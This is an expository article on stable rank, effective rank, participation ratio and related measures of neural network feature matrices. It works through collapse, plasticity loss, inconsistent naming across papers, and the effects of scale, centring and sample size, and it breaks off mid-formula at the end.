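# Stable rank and effective rank as measures of what a neural network's features can do

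## Feature matrices, singular values and collapse

Stable rank and effective rank measure how many independent directions a neural network's activations occupy. Each is a single number computed from the singular values of a table of activations, which measure the strength of each direction. Researchers who train image models without labels use this number to guess which of several models has the best features. Others, who work on reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) or on networks that must keep learning as their tasks change, monitor it for signs that a network is losing the ability to learn. They disagree about what a low value means, partly because "collapse" and "capacity" each have several meanings in this literature.

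### The feature matrix

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the values it receives. For n inputs and a layer with d units, the activations form an n × d table with one row per input and one column per unit. This table is called the feature matrix, Φ.

Many papers take Φ from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, because the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) write an agent's estimate of a situation's value, meaning how good the situation is, as a vector of features multiplied by a vector of weights. If two situations have the same row in Φ, they get the same value whatever the final weights are.

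The measured rank depends on the inputs used to build the feature matrix. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 5,000 game states, while *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) used a minibatch of 256 samples. A matrix with 256 rows cannot have a rank above 256, however wide the layer.

### Singular values and the covariance spectrum

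A direction in feature space is a list of weights w, one for each unit in the layer, whose squares sum to 1. The product Φw holds one number per input, and its length (the square root of the sum of squares) measures how far the features extend along w. The first singular value, σ1, is the largest length over all directions. The second, σ2, is the largest over directions at right angles to the one that gives σ1, and each later singular value is the largest over directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Φ maps the sphere of all unit-length directions to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes.

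Suppose a layer with two units produces the feature rows (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) for four inputs. The units mostly rise and fall together. Combining them with weights (1, 1)/√2 gives one value per input, and the vector of these four values has length σ1 = √18, about 4.24. The weights (1, −1)/√2, which take the difference between the units, give σ2 = √2, about 1.41. The features therefore vary in two directions, but σ1 is three times σ2.

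Each column in this example averages zero. The columns of real activations seldom do unless they are centred, which means subtracting each unit's mean. For a centred matrix with n rows, the singular values determine the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the features along one of the directions above and equals σ²/n, which here gives 18/4 = 4.5 and 2/4 = 0.5. This relation generally fails without centring. Adding 10 to every entry raises σ1 to 28.6 but leaves σ2 at 1.41, because the strongest direction now mostly reflects the average activation.

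Papers also differ in which matrix they decompose. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) plots the singular values of the centred covariance matrix. These are the squares of the singular values of the centred features, up to a factor of n, so a tenfold gap between two directions of Φ appears as a hundredfold gap in the plot.

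### Why the ordinary rank is no use

The algebraic rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which equals the number of independent directions it contains. It is nearly useless for measured activations because tiny errors can change it. If a layer has just two units and they are exact copies of each other, its feature matrix has rank 1, but changing one entry by a ten-millionth, about the size of a rounding error in standard 32-bit arithmetic, raises the rank to 2. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call the rank ill-posed for this reason. A low-rank matrix with a little added noise generally has full rank, so the algebraic rank of a measured feature matrix is usually just the number of its rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

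Ubaru, Saad and Seghouane (2016) point out in *Fast estimation of approximate matrix ranks using spectral densities* that the obvious repair, counting only the singular values above some threshold, is meaningful only when the spectrum has a clear gap. If the singular values are 50, 40, 30, 0.001 and 0.0009, any sensible threshold gives a count of three. But the singular values in Ipsen and Saibaba's example, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, have no such gap, and the count rises from four at a threshold of 0.1 to seven at 0.01 and ten at 0.001.

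Soft counts avoid the cut-off by weighting each direction by its strength. Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared one, and on the halving example it never exceeds 4/3, however large the matrix. Effective rank uses the entropy of the singular values. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) uses an entropy-based count for image models because rounding error alone can greatly change the ordinary rank.

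### Four kinds of collapse

The simplest kind is complete collapse, in which the network maps every input to the same point. This is always a risk in self-supervised learning. A typical method trains the network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of an image, and a network that gives the same output for every image does this perfectly.

Dimensional collapse is less obvious because the outputs differ from input to input but lie along only a few directions. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows both kinds of collapse in one set-up, which trains a network without the usual safeguards on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's 128 output dimensions had a standard deviation of zero, and a linear classifier on the learned features reached 35.44% accuracy. Forcing each output dimension to have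 unit variance prevented complete collapse and raised accuracy to 70.85%, but the dimensions were then near-copies of one another, with an average correlation of 0.99. Also removing the correlations raised accuracy to 84.41%. The training loss did not reveal these failures, as it was 0.00 for the worst network and 39.04 for the best.

Contrastive methods also push the outputs for different images apart, but those outputs don't always fill the whole space. Jing and colleagues trained one such method, SimCLR, for 100 epochs on the ImageNet photographs and found that several of its 128 embedding dimensions had collapsed, with singular values that dropped to zero.

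Neural collapse is a different phenomenon, which its discoverers regard as beneficial. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after they stopped making errors on the training set. They split the covariance of the last-layer features into between-class and within-class parts. The within-class part shrank towards zero, so that all pictures of cats, for example, ended up at nearly the same point. The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another. With C classes, this arrangement has C − 1 directions of equal strength after centring. A ten-class network would then use nine directions even if its last layer had 512 units, and a rank measure would fall steeply. Across three architectures and seven datasets, accuracy on new images tended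 to improve during the same phase.

The last kind concerns single units. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each unit by its average absolute activation divided by the average for its layer, and call it dormant if the score is at or below a small threshold. On CIFAR-10 with fixed labels, the share of dormant units fell during training, but it rose when they periodically reshuffled the labels, jumping at each shuffle. This suggests that changing targets are a cause. In reinforcement learning, the targets change constantly because the agent computes them from its own estimates (bootstrapping).

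Dormancy, like rank, depends on the inputs used to measure it. In an experiment in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of dead units fell as training continued, partly because the evaluation set grew from 5 classes to 100, so more units responded to at least one image.

A unit that outputs zero on every input gives Φ a column of zeros, which removes one possible direction. But a layer whose units are all active can still have a rank of 1 if the units are copies of one another. Dormant units and low rank often occur together, but Klein and colleagues consider the causal relation between them unclear.

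### Three meanings of capacity

Researchers who write that a network with low-rank features has lost capacity may mean any of three things. One is expressive capacity, the range of functions the architecture could compute under some setting of its weights. Training does not change this range.

Features can also be judged by what a linear readout can extract from them as they now stand. If every layer but the last is frozen and the feature matrix has r non-zero singular values, the possible outputs on the n inputs fill an r-dimensional space, and the readout cannot fit any target outside it. To produce an output of length 1 along a direction with singular value σ, the final weights need a length of 1/σ, which is around ten million for a direction made of rounding error. Under gradient descent on a squared error, the output along that direction also changes at a rate proportional to σ². Weak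 directions therefore add to the rank but are almost useless in practice, which is the best argument for a soft count. Garrido and colleagues appeal to a related result, Cover's theorem, by which a linear classifier fits its training labels better as the rank of its input rises.

The third meaning of what a network's features can do is what the whole network can reach with further training. This can differ even between networks that compute the same function. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney compare two networks that output zero everywhere, one because its final weights are zero and the other because all its units are stuck at zero. The first can adapt to new targets far more easily.

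The rank of the feature matrix describes what the readout can do with the current features. Any claim that low rank harms future learning also requires evidence that low rank limits what training can reach, since the earlier layers might rebuild the features once the targets change.

### Measuring plasticity directly

The ability of a network to fit new targets by further training from its current weights is its plasticity. No theory of rank is needed to measure it. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define it as

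P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)]

where θ stands for the current weights, θ* for the weights after a fixed amount of training on a new target, ℓ for the remaining error, E for the average over many such targets, and b for the error of a trivial baseline. A higher value means a more adaptable network. The baseline cancels when one compares two checkpoints (saved states) of the same network.

They paused an agent's training every 5,000 steps, copied its weights, and trained the copies on 10 random functions for 2,000 steps each. Then they recorded the remaining error and resumed the original run. They made the random functions by applying a rapidly oscillating sine function to the outputs of freshly initialised networks. They also shifted the targets to match the agent's current average prediction, because an older agent's predictions have drifted away from zero and it would otherwise start at a disadvantage.

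The result depends on the training budget and the targets. In the 2022 paper by Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, the budget was 50,000 steps, enough for a slow-learning network to catch up with a fast one. Near-random targets also test very general flexibility, and a network could do badly on them yet adapt well to tasks similar to its old ones.

A second approach compares the old network with a new one. Klein and colleagues build this into their definition by subtracting the error of a freshly initialised network trained on the same final task. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 100 classes of images, adding five at a time. Its accuracy would have dropped anyway, because 100 classes are harder to tell apart than five, so at each stage they trained another network from scratch on the same classes. The old network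 was ahead at first but 5% behind by the end.

Sokar and colleagues ran a similar test on a game-playing network with many dormant units, training it to imitate a better agent. Its performance got worse as training went on, while a freshly initialized network kept improving. This establishes that the old network had lost plasticity, but not that the dormant units caused the loss, because its earlier training had changed all its other weights as well.

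### Damage, compression or neither

In some experiments, a low rank looks like damage. In *Force without transmission* (2026), the stable rank of deep networks collapsed during training and, in all eight collapses of the main study, was still below the recovery threshold after 4,000 further steps. Neural collapse suggests efficient compression instead, though *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) argues that the two readings are compatible, because the same geometry helps on a fixed task and moves the network towards states from which it learns new tasks poorly. A low rank may also reflect neither damage nor compression. Across 2,268 small synthetic models in *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), the lowest rank that the features reached had no detectable correlation with the rank of the task, and varied instead with the network's depth and activation function. *Predicting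 Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reviews work that includes counterexamples in which both representation rank and dormancy are misleading indicators of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues, who found that rank and plasticity fell together, write that the fall in rank "in itself is not necessarily a problem", but that a low-rank solution may be a bad starting point for learning something new.

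## The formulas and how they differ

Papers that report a fall in rank often use different formulas, which can give results that differ fiftyfold for the same matrix. The formulas differ in how much they count weak directions. For example, a feature matrix with 100 columns might have one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, so that one direction is ten times as strong as each of the others. Its rank is 1.99, 3.9, 19.7, 88.2, 99 or 100, depending on the formula.

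### Stable rank

As a formula, the stable rank of a feature matrix Φ is

sr(Φ) = (σ1² + σ2² + … + σr²) / σ1²

where r is the algebraic rank. The strongest direction counts as 1, a direction half as strong counts as 1/4, and a direction a tenth as strong counts as 1/100. The example therefore has a stable rank of 1 + 99/100 = 1.99. The numerator equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of Φ, so a computer needs only that sum and σ1, not the whole spectrum.

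Stable rank comes from work on matrices too large to fit in a computer's memory. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008) called it the numerical rank in *Sampling from Large Matrices*, where they studied how many randomly chosen rows are enough to recover the main directions of such a matrix. They drew each row with a probability proportional to its squared length and proved that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of rows needed grows in proportion to r log r, where r is the stable rank. The best earlier result had required r².

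Their guarantee allows an error of εσ1, where ε is a fraction chosen in advance. With ε = 0.1, the allowed error in the example is 1, which is as large as each of the 99 weaker singular values, so the sample could miss all 99 of those directions and still satisfy the theorem. Stable rank was thus designed for problems in which a direction matters only if its strength is comparable to that of the strongest, which may not be true of a network's features.

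The word "stable" refers to small errors such as rounding, which barely move this measure.

### Effective rank

Effective rank comes from signal processing, where engineers often look for the parameter values at which a matrix loses rank. Gradient descent cannot minimise the algebraic rank, which changes only in whole steps. The usual substitute is to minimise the smallest singular value, but this requires knowing the lowest possible rank in advance and is very sensitive to noise. In 2007, Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a continuous alternative. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, compute the entropy of the resulting fractions, and take the exponential:

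q_i = σ_i / (σ1 + … + σr)

erank(Φ) = exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i)

Entropy measures how evenly the fractions are spread. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is ln k and its exponential is k. In the running example, the strong direction has a fraction of 10/109 and each weak one has 1/109, which gives an effective rank of 88.2.

Roy and Vetterli illustrate the measure with a 4 × 4 matrix with a correlation parameter ρ. The effective rank is 4 when ρ is 0, about 3.1 when ρ is 0.5 and about 1.5 when ρ is 0.9, while the algebraic rank stays at 4. They also tested the measure on a practical problem, recovering a parameter of heat-like sources from measurements. Without noise, both the effective rank and the smallest singular value had their minimum at the right answer, about 1.04. With a little noise, the effective rank still indicated the answer, but the smallest singular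 value gave almost no information about it.

Effective rank also has a more concrete meaning, which Roy and Vetterli adapt from a 1960 result by the information theorist L. L. Campbell. Suppose a random vector has M uncorrelated components with variances σ1, …, σM. Choosing one component from each of R independent copies of the vector and multiplying them together gives M^R possible products, most of which have a tiny variance. Campbell showed that, as R grows, keeping only the K products with the largest variance loses a vanishing share of the total variance, where K^(1/R) approaches the effective rank. The effective rank is therefore the number of components in each copy that matter on average.

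In this argument the singular values serve as variances, but the variances of centred features are proportional to the squares of the singular values of Φ. To count the significant dimensions of the features in Campbell's sense, one should therefore square the singular values first, which gives 19.7 for the example instead of 88.2. Campbell's result also concerns products over many independent draws. A readout handles one input at a time, so we cannot use the theorem to determine how many directions a readout can use.

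### Participation ratio

The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ_i of the covariance matrix:

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

For centred features, each λ_i is proportional to σ_i², so this equals (Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴.

The participation ratio is 1 divided by the probability that two independent random picks give the same direction, where the probability of picking each direction is its share of the variance. In the example, the strong direction has just over half the variance (100/199), so both picks land on it about a quarter of the time. They almost never land on the same weak direction, so the participation ratio is about 3.92.

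*Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026) traces the name to a 1970 condensed matter physics paper by Bell and Dean. Neuroscientists compute the same quantity from recordings of neural activity and call it the dimension of a representation.

### The 99% rank and feature rank

Two other measures, both from reinforcement learning, use a cut-off. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know how many components of the features were available for a linear approximation of an agent's values. They took the smallest k for which

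(σ1 + … + σk) / (σ1 + … + σd) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = 0.01. This is the 99% rank. The singular values in the example sum to 109, and 99% of that is 107.91. The strong direction and 98 of the weak ones add up to 108, so the 99% rank is 99. A direction can count fully here even if it is far weaker than the first, as long as there are enough others like it. The measure leaves out only the weakest directions, which together make up at most 1% of the sum.

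Feature rank has a fixed threshold instead. It is the number of singular values for which

σ_i / √n > ε

where n is the number of inputs. Dividing by √n gives the root-mean-square size of the features along each direction, which settles to a limit as n grows. If the matrix in the example came from 5,000 inputs, the scaled singular values would be 0.141 and 0.0141. The feature rank would be 100 with a threshold of 0.01 but only 1 with a threshold of 0.02.

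Lyle and colleagues, who proposed feature rank in a 2022 paper, chose an absolute threshold to detect agents whose features all shrink towards zero. If every activation became a hundred times smaller, the feature rank at a threshold of 0.01 would fall from 100 to 0. The stable rank, participation ratio, effective rank and 99% rank would not change, because each depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values.

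### A common family

Stable rank, participation ratio, effective rank (with squared values) and algebraic rank are all members of one family. Let p_i = σ_i² / Σσ² be the share of the i-th direction in the sum of squares. The Rényi entropy of order α, a generalisation of ordinary entropy, is

H_α = ln(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

and its exponential is a count of directions:

N_α = (Σ p_i^α)^(1/(1−α))

Higher orders give less weight to weak directions. At order 0, every non-zero share contributes 1 to the sum, so N_0 is the algebraic rank. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which is the effective rank computed from squared singular values. At order 2, the formula gives the participation ratio, 1/Σp_i². As the order goes to infinity, the largest share, p1, dominates the sum, and the limit is the stable rank, 1/p1.

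The four measures always come in the same order of size. To see why, pick a direction at random with probability p_i and note its share, which is also p_i. The average share depends on the kind of average. The harmonic mean is 1/r, the geometric mean is exp(Σ p_i ln p_i), and the arithmetic mean is Σp_i². The largest share is p1. For any positive numbers, the harmonic mean is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the arithmetic mean, which is at most the maximum. Each measure is 1 divided by one of these quantities, which reverses the order:

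stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank (squared) ≤ rank

In the example, these are 1.99, 3.92, 19.7 and 100. All four agree only when the non-zero singular values are equal.

Stable rank and participation ratio can't differ by much when both are small. Σp_i² is at least p_1², so the participation ratio is at most the square of the stable rank. In the example, the stable rank is 1.99, so the limit is 1.99² = 3.96, and the participation ratio is close to it.

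Effective rank has no such limit. Suppose one direction has half the variance and m equal directions share the other half. The stable rank is then 2 and the participation ratio is below 4, however large m is. But the effective rank, computed from squared singular values, is 2√m, which is 20 for 100 weak directions and 200 for 10,000. If training reduced m from 10,000 to 100, effective rank would fall tenfold while stable rank stayed at 2.

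### Why squaring matters

Squaring widens the gaps between singular values. In the example, it raises the strong direction's share from 9% to 50%. Without squaring, the shares are more even, so the entropy and therefore the effective rank are higher.

This holds for every spectrum. Let the shares be proportional to σ_i^t, so that t = 1 gives Roy and Vetterli's version and t = 2 gives the squared one. Differentiating the entropy H with respect to t gives

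dH/dt = −t · Var(ln σ)

where the variance is over directions, weighted by their shares. A variance cannot be negative, so the entropy never rises as t increases. At t = 0, all non-zero directions have equal shares and the exponential of the entropy is the algebraic rank. The unsquared effective rank therefore always lies between the squared version and the algebraic rank.

Squaring the singular values makes the most difference when many directions are very weak. For example, in a layer of 512 units with one singular value of 1 and 511 of 0.01, the weak directions make up only about 5% of the sum of squares but 84% of the plain sum. The effective rank is 1.6 with squared values and about 288 with unsquared values. The 99% rank, which also uses unsquared values, is 506. If the weak directions are noise, the two larger numbers mostly measure noise.

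Roy and Vetterli remark that the basic properties of effective rank, such as its bounds and scale invariance, hold with minor modifications if another norm replaces the plain sum, so these properties don't determine whether to square the singular values. The choice depends on the purpose. Squared values suit questions about how the variance is distributed. Unsquared values are more sensitive to the loss of weak directions, which might be useful if those directions contain information that a later task needs.

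Starting from the covariance matrix has the same effect as squaring the singular values, so Roy and Vetterli's unsquared formula applied to that matrix gives 19.7 in the example. Stable rank also depends on which matrix one uses. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that the stable rank of ΦᵀΦ never exceeds that of Φ, and in the example it is 1.01 for ΦᵀΦ and 1.99 for Φ.

The measures also react differently when the spectrum changes. In the second column of numbers below, the strong singular value has grown from 10 to 100. In the third, it is still 10, but 49 of the 99 weak directions have disappeared.

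| Measure | One 10, 99 ones | One 100, 99 ones | One 10, 50 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.99 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| Participation ratio | 3.92 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Effective rank, squared | 19.7 | 1.11 | 6.96 |
| Effective rank, unsquared | 88.2 | 19.7 | 40.9 |
| 99% rank | 99 | 99 | 51 |
| Algebraic rank | 100 | 100 | 51 |

When the strong direction grows and the others stay the same, the stable rank falls almost to its minimum of 1, while the 99% rank stays at 99. The strong direction can grow just because the average activation has grown, if the features aren't centred. When half the weak directions disappear, the 99% rank roughly halves, but the stable rank falls by only a quarter. A fall in stable rank is therefore poor evidence that any direction has been lost, and a single direction can come to dominate while the 99% rank stays steady.

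The 99% rank is not part of the entropy family and has no fixed place in the ordering. It is larger than the unsquared effective rank in all three columns. But with 1,000 equal singular values, it would be smaller, at 990 compared with an effective rank of 1,000.

### Which properties of rank survive

For any non-zero matrix, stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank lie between 1 and the algebraic rank. Like the algebraic rank, they stay the same if one multiplies the matrix by a non-zero constant, transposes it or rotates the feature space.

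Most of the rules for how algebraic rank behaves when matrices are edited or combined do not hold for stable rank. Deleting a column can never raise the algebraic rank, but Ipsen and Saibaba show that it can raise the stable rank. Their example is a diagonal matrix with one large entry and ones elsewhere on the diagonal. With 100 columns and a large entry of 10, it has the same spectrum as the running example. Deleting the column that contains the 10 leaves 99 equal singular values, so the stable rank rises from 1.99 to 99, while the algebraic rank falls from 100 to 99.

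When a very active unit goes dead, the spectrum changes as if its column had been deleted. The layer loses a direction, yet its stable rank can rise fiftyfold. In this example, the participation ratio and both versions of effective rank would also rise to 99. Feature rank cannot rise this way, because deleting a column never increases any singular value and so cannot push more of them over a fixed threshold.

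The algebraic rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, but stable rank can also break this rule. For example, a diagonal matrix with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 2 has a stable rank of 4.96, and the matrix of the running example has a stable rank of 1.99. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the 10s and leaves 99 ones, so the result has a stable rank of 99.

The rule that the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks does carry over to covariance matrices and others with no negative eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli prove it for effective rank, and leave open whether it holds for all matrices. Ipsen and Saibaba prove it for the intrinsic dimension, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. The intrinsic dimension of ΦᵀΦ equals the stable rank of Φ, and stacking two batches of inputs adds their ΦᵀΦ matrices. So if a layer has a stable rank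 of 3 on one batch and 4 on another, its stable rank on the two together is at most 7, provided that any centring subtracts the same means from both.

It may be much lower than either, however. In another of Ipsen and Saibaba's examples, adding a matrix of rank 1 sharply reduces the intrinsic dimension. Suppose a batch of features has 99 directions of strength 1, and therefore a stable rank of 99. Adding one outlier input, whose feature vector has length 10 and points in a new direction, raises the algebraic rank to 100 but lowers the stable rank to 1.99.

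The most important failure concerns invertible transformations, which are linear changes that one can undo exactly. Multiplying a matrix by an invertible one never changes its algebraic rank. Ipsen and Saibaba show that it can move the stable rank to either extreme. If a square matrix has algebraic rank r, stretching its weaker directions until all r are equal raises the stable rank to r. Shrinking every direction but one by a further factor α gives

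1 + (r − 1)α²

which gets as close to 1 as one likes. With r = 100 and α = 0.01, it is 1.01. The participation ratio and effective rank can move between the same extremes, since they too equal r when all the directions are equal and approach 1 when a single direction dominates.

A network's final layer can compensate for an invertible linear transformation of the features. If an invertible matrix B turns the features Φ into ΦB, changing the final weights from w to B⁻¹w leaves every output the same, because ΦB · B⁻¹w = Φw. The set of outputs the final layer can produce is also the same. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even if one has features of stable rank 1.01 and the other has features of stable rank 100.

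A soft rank therefore can't be read simply as the number of different outputs that the last layer could express. It can still be informative about learning, because gradient descent fits targets more slowly along weak directions, and an invertible transformation changes which directions are weak. But any claim about learning depends on how the network is trained as well as on what its features make possible.

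### One name, several formulas

Papers use the name "effective rank" for different quantities. Ipsen and Saibaba note that stable rank is also called "effective rank" and "numerical rank", though "numerical rank" usually means the number of singular values above a small threshold. Kumar and colleagues use "effective rank" for the 99% rank, which they write as srank. Balduzzi uses it for the participation ratio, computed on a matrix of sensitivities (how a system's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs) rather than on features.

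"Stable rank" has at least three meanings. The best-known case is Dohare and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* paper on loss of plasticity. Its main text reports a falling stable rank without a formula, and its Methods section defines the term as the smallest k for which the first k singular values sum to more than 99% of the total. This is the 99% rank with unsquared values. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, the paper uses Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. Neither measure is stable rank in the original sense, the sum of squared singular values divided by the largest square, so the paper's results are not evidence about that quantity.

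*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing remedies for plasticity loss in reinforcement learning, also defines "Stable Rank" as the 99% rank. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a network design for reinforcement learning, uses the name for a third quantity, the number of singular values above a fixed threshold τ. Both papers describe their measure as reflecting the "diversity and richness of the representations learned by the network".

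The definition in *SimBa* is also ambiguous, because it mentions a decomposition of the covariance matrix but then refers to singular values of the features. If the threshold applies to the covariance eigenvalues σ²/n, a τ of 0.01 corresponds to a threshold of 0.1 on σ/√n, the quantity that feature rank uses.

The same researchers may use different formulas in different work. *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies plasticity in a common type of image model and uses "srank" for the true stable rank. Caihao Sun and Jiayu Chen co-wrote both this paper and *Plasticine*, in which "Stable Rank" means the 99% rank. The 2026 paper also gives an entropy formula for effective rank, but does not specify whether its p_i come from squared or unsquared singular values.

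| Source | Name in the source | Quantity | Value for the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudelson and Vershynin | numerical rank | stable rank | 1.99 |
| Sun and colleagues | stable rank, srank | stable rank | 1.99 |
| Balduzzi | effective rank, transparency | participation ratio | 3.92 |
| Roy and Vetterli | effective rank | effective rank, unsquared | 88.2 |
| Kumar and colleagues | effective rank, srank | 99% rank | 99 |
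| Dohare and colleagues | stable rank | 99% rank | 99 |
| Yuan and colleagues | stable rank | 99% rank | 99 |
| Lee and colleagues | stable-rank | count above a threshold | depends on τ |

A reader who finds "srank" in a paper on plasticity thus cannot tell from the name whether the running example would score 1.99 or 99. The size of the reported numbers sometimes helps. A value of 300 in a layer of 512 units is unlikely to be a true stable rank, because the squared singular values would have to sum to 300 times the largest, which requires an unusually even spectrum. A fractional value is a weaker sign of stable rank, because the 99% rank is a whole number for any single matrix but can be fractional when researchers average it over several runs.

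Papers also apply these formulas to weight matrices, where a high value can mean something different. Ipsen and Saibaba cite theoretical bounds by which lowering the stable rank of a network's weights can reduce its error on new data. But they also cite evidence that a higher stable rank goes with better performance in recommender systems. Those matrices hold a learned list of numbers for each user and item, so they are closer to a feature matrix than to a layer's weights.

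## How scale, centring and sample size change the number

Two people can apply the same formula to the same network and get very different ranks, depending on the scale of the activations, whether they centre them, how many inputs they sample and where those inputs come from.

### Scale

The ratio measures (stable rank, participation ratio, effective rank and the 99% rank) do not depend on the overall scale of the activations. Ipsen and Saibaba define the stable rank of a zero matrix as 0, so if features shrank evenly towards zero, their stable rank would stay the same and drop to 0 only when they were exactly zero.

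Feature rank would fall much sooner because its threshold is absolute. Lyle and colleagues show how features might vanish in a simplified model of an agent that never receives a reward. In this model, many linear readouts with fixed random weights predict values from the same features. As training drives every prediction to zero, it also shrinks every state's features to zero. The feature rank goes to 0, but the 99% rank settles at 1.

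It settles at 1 because the directions shrink at different speeds. The slowest to shrink is the one in which all states have the same value. Suppose the agent's discount factor, the weight it gives to a reward one step later, is 0.99. After training for a time t, this shared part of the features shrinks to e^(−0.01t) of its original size. A part that differs between states, and whose expected value halves with each step of the game, shrinks to e^(−0.505t). If both start at the same size and the threshold for feature rank is a hundredth of that size, both measures fall to 1 at about t = 9, when the differences between states have almost disappeared. Only feature rank later falls to 0, at about t = 460.

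A fixed threshold makes feature rank depend on the scale of the activations. In the running example (one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1) with 5,000 inputs, the feature rank at a threshold of 0.02 is 1. If every activation doubled, the 99 smaller singular values, divided by the square root of the number of inputs, would rise from 0.0141 to 0.0283, and the feature rank would jump to 100. No new direction would have appeared, and the final layer could undo the change by halving its weights. A rise in feature rank during training may therefore mean only that the activations have grown, and recording their average size as well would help check this.

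Changing the scale of one unit affects the ratio measures too, because it changes that unit's share of the total. Suppose each of the 100 units in the running example accounts for one direction. Ipsen and Saibaba use a matrix of this form to show that dividing the strong unit's activations by 10 leaves 100 equal directions. The stable rank rises from 1.99 to 100, and the participation ratio and both versions of effective rank also become 100. The 99% rank happens to stay at 99, but multiplying the strong unit's activations by 1,000 instead would lower it to 1.

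The scale of a unit's output can change without changing the network's function. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise output the input. If the bias and all the weights into such a unit are divided by 10, and all the weights out of it are multiplied by 10, the unit's output is divided by 10 but every output of the network stays the same.

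Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, worked out how much unequal scales lower the participation ratio. They studied neurons in rats, but the algebra is the same for artificial units. N uncorrelated units have a participation ratio of N if their variances are all equal, but only about N/2 if the standard deviation of the variances is as large as their mean. A layer of 512 uncorrelated units could therefore have a participation ratio of about 256 just because some units vary more than others.

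Dividing each unit by its standard deviation would remove this effect, but it would also give a nearly dead unit, whose tiny variation might be rounding error, as much weight as an active one.

### Centring

Suppose the strong direction in the running example is the mean activation, so it adds the same amount to every input's features. Centring removes this direction and leaves the other 99 unchanged, because their values already average zero over the inputs. The stable rank rises from 1.99 to 99, as it does when the strong unit goes dead. The participation ratio and both versions of effective rank also become 99, while the 99% rank is 99 both before and after centring.

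ReLU features are especially prone to this because they are never negative, so every unit that is active on some input has a positive mean. The effect is large even in an untrained layer. Suppose the value entering each unit follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, which may differ from unit to unit. After the ReLU, the unit's mean output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, and its mean squared output is s²/2. Over n inputs, the squares of all the activations add up to about n · Σs²/2. The mean activation alone contributes n · Σs²/(2π), and σ1² is at least that large, so

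stable rank ≤ (Σs²/2) / (Σs²/2π) = π

With a large sample, the stable rank without centring is at most about 3.14, regardless of the layer's width or how its units are correlated. For a layer of 512 independent units with equal variances, centring raises the stable rank from 3.1 to 512.

*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) proves that, for ReLU and other common activation functions, the stable rank of the first layer's activations stays below a small constant that does not depend on the layer's weights. The paper also reports low stable ranks throughout the training of a three-layer network that learned to multiply three of its inputs. A stable rank of 3 in an uncentred ReLU layer is therefore not evidence of collapse.

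A tolerance that is too loose can also exclude every direction except the mean. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) counts the directions in which alignment training has shifted a language model's activations. Raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.20 reduced the count to 1 for the Llama and Gemma models, leaving only the mean shift.

Whether to centre depends on the question. Centred features are right for counting the ways a layer distinguishes its inputs, because a direction in which all inputs have the same value cannot help tell them apart, and a readout with a bias term does not need it. But the mean affects the speed of learning if the network is trained on the uncentred features. Gradient descent becomes unstable when its steps are too large compared with 1/σ1², so a strong mean direction forces small steps. In the running example, the readout would then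 learn 100 times more slowly along the other 99 directions than along the mean.

There are also two ways to centre features. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, recommend subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs to study how a layer represents a set of inputs, and subtracting each input's mean over the units to study how the units vary together. The results generally differ. If a collapsed layer gives the features (1, 2, 3) for every input, subtracting the unit means leaves only zeros, while subtracting each input's mean leaves a matrix of rank 1 with (−1, 0, 1) in every row.

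### Sample size

A feature matrix cannot have a rank above its number of inputs, and centring lowers this limit by one. A small sample lowers the measured rank well before it reaches the limit, however. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

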